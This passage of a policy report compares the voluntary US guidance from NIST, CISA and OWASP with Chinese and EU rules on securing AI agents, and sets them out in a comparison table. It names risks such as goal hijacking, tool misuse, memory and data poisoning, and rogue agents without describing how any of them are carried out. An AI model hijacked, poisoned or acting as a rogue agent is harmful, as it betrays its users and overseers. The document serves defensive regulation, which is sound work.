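The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 15. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops technical standards, published a classification of attacks on AI systems in 2025. The classification covers data poisoning, model poisoning and prompt injection, and describes the limits of the known defenses. In early 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure agents and began an initiative on standards for them. NIST's guidance and standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires companies to follow them.

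The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from three allied countries. It advises organizations to record where their data came from, sign and encrypt it, control who can change it and check it for poisoned material. The guidance is also voluntary. It is useful to developers who train models but offers little to someone who has connected an agent to their email.

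OWASP comes closest to covering everything that can go wrong with an agent. In December 2025, it published a list of the ten main risks to agent applications:

1. Hijacking of the agent's goal
2. Misuse of tools
3. Abuse of identity and privileges
4. Weaknesses in the supply chain
5. Unexpected execution of code
6. Poisoning of memory and context
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Failures that spread from one agent to others
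9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

Poisoned training data and models have their own entry on a separate OWASP list for applications that use language models, so a developer who works only from the agent list could easily overlook them. Both lists are voluntary, and OWASP has no power to inspect anyone.

### The documents compared

| Document | Legal force | Permissions | Data | Supply chain | Poisoning |
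|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Implementation Opinions | Guidance | Three classes of decision | Research on privacy and data security | Future standards and shared warnings | Data poisoning, as a risk to prevent |
| China's device notice | Condition for a network license | Closer management of permission use | Closer management of data security | Review of upgrades | Not in the official announcement |
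| AIIA's guide | Voluntary | Least privilege and regular reviews | Limits on access, memory and export | Allowlists for add-ons | Poisoned retrieval, and checks on models |
| EU decision on Android | Binding on Google | User consent, and certification for five features | Access equal to Google's | Certification of assistants | No specific rule in the Commission's explanation |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Binding on high-risk systems from 2027 or 2028 | Resistance to unauthorized changes | Protection against attacks on confidentiality | Pre-trained components | Data and model poisoning |
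| NIST's classification | Voluntary | Risks from agents' tools | Attacks on privacy | Attacks through suppliers | Data and model poisoning |
| CISA's guidance | Voluntary | Control over who can change data | Encryption, safe storage and deletion | Records of origin and signatures | Poisoned training data |
| OWASP's agent list | Voluntary | Abuse of privileges and tools | Theft through a hijacked agent | A separate entry | Memory and context |

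The binding rules rarely depend on how much an agent can do on a device. The AI Act's requirements depend mainly on a system's purpose, and China's license requirements depend on the type of device. The Android decision is the exception because it ties certification to particular abilities, such as operating another app's screen. A command-line agent on a programmer's laptop can do more damage than most phone assistants, but none of the three normally covers it. Its user depends on general privacy and product security laws, and on any voluntary advice its developer chose to follow.
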